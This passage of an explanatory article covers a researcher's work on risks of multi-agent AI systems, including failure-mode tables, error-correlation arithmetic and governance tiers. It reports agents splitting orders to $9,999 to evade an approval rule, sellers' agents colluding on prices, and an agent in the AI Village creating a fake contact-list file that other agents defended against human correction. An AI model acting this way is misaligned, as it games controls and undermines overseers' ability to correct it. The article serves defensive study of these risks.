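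Researchers still face these trade-offs. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (2025) notes that making a model fairer often reduces its predictive performance and that definitions of fairness conflict, and it proposes causal methods to balance these goals. The 2020 method is purely statistical, so it can make premiums less dependent on race but cannot estimate how a higher premium affects the person who pays it, which is the kind of question Caetano had raised in 2018. His colleagues at Gradient Institute took up causal effects in 2021, publishing an explainer on estimating the impact of interventions and an article on using machine learning to evaluate public policy.

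## Assessing the risks of AI agents as chief scientist

Alongside his honorary post at ANU, Caetano leads research as chief scientist and advises governments, industry and civil society on AI policy and practice, according to Gradient Institute. The institute announced his appointment to the OECD Network of Experts on AI, which gives the OECD policy, technical and business advice. His OECD profile now lists him as a former participant and as a contributor to the organisation's AI Wonk blog.

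Caetano's recent published work is about AI agents, software that uses a language model to plan and carry out actions towards a goal set by people. An agent acts, checks the result, revises its plan and acts again, often without anyone approving each step. The algorithms he designed at Ambiata made one decision about one customer, and the institute's early fairness research adjusted the scores of one model. An agent's output, by contrast, may go straight to another agent, which then acts on it.

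### Public statements on risk and regulation

Few of Caetano's own statements on regulation are easy to find. The clearest is from May 2023, when he told the Australian Financial Review that regulators should watch anyone using vast amounts of computing power for machine learning, to stop "bad actors" from creating harmful systems (Gradient Institute, *Regulators urged to monitor the AI power struggle closely for potential risks*, 2023). He argued that models gain qualitatively new capabilities as their size and computing power increase, while most proposals for regulation covered only algorithms and data.

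A rule of this kind would cover very large training runs but do little about the failures he and his colleagues studied later, which depend on how people connect agents to one another.

Gradient Institute set out a fuller position in its response to the Australian government's discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. It wanted existing laws and sector regulators to cover particular uses of AI, and separate standards and international agreements to cover the most capable models. It also proposed a government body with technical expertise, which could help existing regulators and perhaps enforce rules on the developers of those models. The institute's notice about the response names no authors, so the response is only indirect evidence of Caetano's own view.

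Meetup's *From AI tools to AI agents and beyond* announced a talk in which Caetano would ask whether AI agents are still tools, whether people can lose control of them, and whether they could be conscious. The announcement does not include his answers. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026* page lists a conversation between Caetano and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on what it would take to trust a safety claim when AI is building AI. It is hard to find public statements by Caetano on pausing AI development or on how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

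### Six ways for agents to fail together

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) examines what can go wrong when several agents work together. Alistair Reid is the lead author, and Caetano is one of the other three. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which supported the work, quotes his summary of its premise: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents."

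Reid and colleagues assumed that one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. A company might have one agent that processes new employees, another that gives them computer access and a third that sets up their pay. Reid and colleagues left out agents belonging to rival companies and concentrated more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones. They did not judge whether a risk is acceptable, because that depends on what the organisation uses the agents for.

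They described six failure modes, each with a hypothetical example.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Agents build on another agent's error | A forecasting agent reads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents order materials, book overtime and hire trucks |
| Communication failure | Agents interpret a message differently | An engineering agent calls a substation "stable", a publicity agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout |
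| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on the same model share its weaknesses | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors | A panel of agents adopts the first speaker's social media plan and drops better options |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents fail to anticipate what others know or will do | One agent orders extra games consoles while another raises the price so far that nobody buys them |
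| Mixed motives | Agents pursue goals that conflict | One agent maximises stock while another minimises the cash tied up in it |

In the last example, the cash agent delays orders, so the stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires the chief financial officer's approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts even though both agents meet their targets.

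Some of the six examples support Caetano's premise better than others. An agent that misreads a chart was unreliable before it joined the group, and better testing of that agent alone could have caught the fault. The two stock-control agents are a stronger case because each does the job the company gave it, and the damage comes from combining them.

### Shared blind spots

Connecting agents can also make a system more reliable. Reid and colleagues note that several agents voting on an answer can correct one another's errors, but only to the extent that those errors are independent.

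Suppose three agents each judge whether a payment is fraudulent, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the company follows the majority. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two agents are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If the agents always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and the second and third agents add nothing.

Real systems probably fall in between. In the middle column below, all the agents fail together on 5% of payments, and each makes enough independent errors on the rest to bring its total error rate to 10%.

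| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three is wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| Majority of five is wrong | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

Adding agents can't bring the middle column below 5%. The bottom row is more worrying for anyone supervising the system. All the agents agree on a wrong answer once in 1,000 payments when their errors are independent, but about once in 20 when half of their errors are shared, and staff are likely to find a unanimous answer reassuring.

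Conformity bias can produce the same false agreement when agents that initially disagree move towards the majority. A company can test for the two causes separately. It first gives each agent the same cases alone and looks for shared errors. Then it shows each agent made-up answers attributed to its peers and counts how often the agent abandons a correct answer.

### Valid measurements and staged testing

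Any such test needs to be valid. Reid and colleagues define a valid test as one that measures what its users intend to measure and supports the conclusions they draw from it. Based on earlier work, Reid and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity.

A test that scores coordination by counting messages in which agents agree has poor construct validity, because agents that all endorse a bad plan would score well. Content validity depends on whether the test covers the relevant situations, such as tight deadlines or one agent lacking information that another has. Criterion validity requires the scores to predict a known result, such as orders delivered on time. External validity requires the findings to hold outside the test. An agent that is greedy in a simple bargaining game, for example, may behave differently when negotiating over a real budget. Consequential validity concerns the harm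 that follows if people trust the test and it is wrong, for example if they approve a system with a serious fault.

The authors recommend testing in stages, so that early mistakes cost little:

1. In a simulation, agents work on simplified tasks in a virtual environment.
2. In a sandbox, they face realistic conditions but remain isolated from real systems.
3. In a pilot, they do real work on a small scale, with extra safeguards and close human supervision.
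4. In full deployment, staff monitor for known failures and look for new ones.

For the misread sales chart, testers could first show the forecasting agent charts in many formats to find the ones it misreads. In a sandbox, they could insert the figure of 105,000 and add up what the other agents spend because of it. They could also time how long a human manager takes to trace the problem to the chart. Closer supervision makes a pilot safer, but it may hide failures that appear once people supervise the agents less.

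Simulations tend to understate the risk because they leave out much of the real environment. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If 2% of runs fail and the factor is 3, the company plans for a 6% failure rate. They advise a larger factor for less trustworthy simulations but give no formula for choosing it, so the result depends on judgement.

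The safety factor also has no effect on a failure that never appears in testing, because any multiple of zero is zero. Even 300 independent runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 1%. The authors recommend provoking rare failures deliberately, for example by adding a malfunctioning agent or cutting off communication. This can show that a failure is possible, though it gives little idea of how often it would occur in normal use.

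### Agents from different organisations

A company can apply all these tests only if it controls all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) covers what happens when it doesn't control them all. Dustin Venini joined the four earlier authors, and the department commissioned and funded the work. It was the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, according to Gradient Institute's *Science-based clarity in an uncertain AI landscape*.

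The paper groups failures into four types. Miscoordination covers misunderstandings between cooperating agents. Propagation is the spread of an error, a false conclusion, private data or a malicious instruction from one agent to another. Strategic failures arise when agents serve owners with different interests, and infrastructure failures arise when agents manipulate or damage the systems they share.

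They also sorted deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share. The failures of each tier also occur in the next.

| Tier | Example | Failures that become prominent | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One company's internal help-desk agents | Miscoordination and propagation | The company |
| Federated governance | A purchasing agent and a supplier's agent, under agreed rules | Strategic failures | Each company for its own agents, and the participants together for the shared system |
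| Open environments | An agent dealing with unknown agents on the web | Infrastructure failures | Each company for its own agent, with collective action needed for the rest |

A system can change tier without its owner doing anything. For example, a company governs every agent in its customer service system until a customer sends their own agent to ask the questions.

Within one company, the most useful control is often a simple one, such as a standard form for requests between agents. Suppose a contractor asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The message omits the departure city, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form with fields for the departure airport and cabin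 class, the booking agent would find them empty and ask for the missing details. The company can require this form because it owns both agents.

When the agents belong to different companies, no single owner can impose such a rule or see the whole interaction. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a web summary of the study, gives the example of two sellers' agents that collude without exchanging a message. One raises its price by $1, the other matches it, and both continue. The participants could agree to pool their monitoring data, look for synchronised price changes and halt trading when they find them.

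The summary also recommends monitoring the agents' written reasoning. Reid and colleagues had warned in 2025 that this text may not reflect the computation behind an agent's action. In the 2026 study, they add that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. Records of what agents do, such as the prices they set, are therefore a safer basis for monitoring.

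In open environments, nobody is in charge of running some controls. For example, one agent can register four identities that vouch for one another to earn a good reputation. A credential limited to one per person would make this harder, but it requires identity registers that are not yet widely established and that one company cannot create alone. In the meantime, a company can restrict what its agent is allowed to do, which also makes the agent less useful. It could instead deal only with agents that meet voluntary standards, but it would need trusted infrastructure to verify this. Reid and colleagues point out such gaps to policymakers without recommending particular policies.

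### The contact list that never existed

The most vivid real case in the 2026 study comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a digital workspace. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs the experiment.

One agent asked another to use a contact list that did not exist. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The other agents treated the file as evidence that the list had once existed and had recently become corrupted. They dropped their other work to recover the list, and kept trying even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

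Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an article that covers the AI Village, describes the general danger that other agents will record a false output and base further decisions on it. In the contact-list case, the file appeared to be a second, independent source for the original error. A record of who had created the file, and when, would have exposed the mistake. Reid and colleagues recommend marking which shared files an agent generated and which someone has verified.

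The agents' resistance to correction matters as much as the original error, because companies often rely on a person to step in. According to Reid and colleagues, existing benchmarks measure how easily an agent switches to a wrong answer, but not how hard it is to correct it afterwards. A single episode in an experiment with agents that had unusual freedom cannot show how common such resistance is.

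### Evidence, framework and the claim to be first

The three tiers and the lists of failure modes are ways of organising the subject, and no experiment could prove them right or wrong. A fair test would be whether companies that use them find more faults before deployment than companies that don't. Both studies mainly bring together other people's research, and the 2026 one adds consultations with industry.

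Cemri and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents. Because this is a share of failures, a company can't use it to predict how often its own system will fail. Barrak studied a chain of agents that planned a task, carried it out and criticised the result. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. This supports the warning about cascades, but it also means that making individual agents more reliable would prevent many cascades.

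Kim and colleagues evaluated over 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Using different models therefore may not remove shared errors. The 60% figure does not measure how often two models fail on the same question, which a company would need to know for the three-agent calculation.

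Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published independent support for the general premise. Its researchers found that current models have tendencies that seem harmless in one agent but can cause failures across a system. They also found that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat one another as long-lived peers. This second finding fits the advice to replace free text with forms.

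There is much less evidence from ordinary businesses. In 2025, Reid and colleagues acknowledged that there was little data on real failures, partly because companies have reputations to protect. The industry consultations for the 2026 study found that few organisations were deliberately connecting their agents, although many had several. Agents may also connect without anyone planning it. Gradient Institute has since described agents at leading AI companies that were meant to work alone but began working together without being told to.

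The department calls the 2026 work a "world-first systematic technical framework" for mapping risks, controls and who can act on them. Other researchers had already classified the risks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation published 18 months earlier, divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion according to the agents' incentives. It also lists seven underlying risk factors, including unequal information, network effects and security, and proposes ways to reduce the risks.

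The first Gradient Institute study only partly overlaps with this. It cites Hammond when discussing mixed motives, but most of its failure modes involve agents that share a goal and still perform badly. The 2026 study is closer to Hammond's subject because it adds agents with conflicting owners.

The study's main addition is to link each risk to whoever can act on it, organised by how much governance the agents share. That combination may well be new, but the department's summary does not compare it with earlier frameworks, and the department paid for the work. The authors' claim that the study "distils the current state of the art" is more modest and easier to defend.
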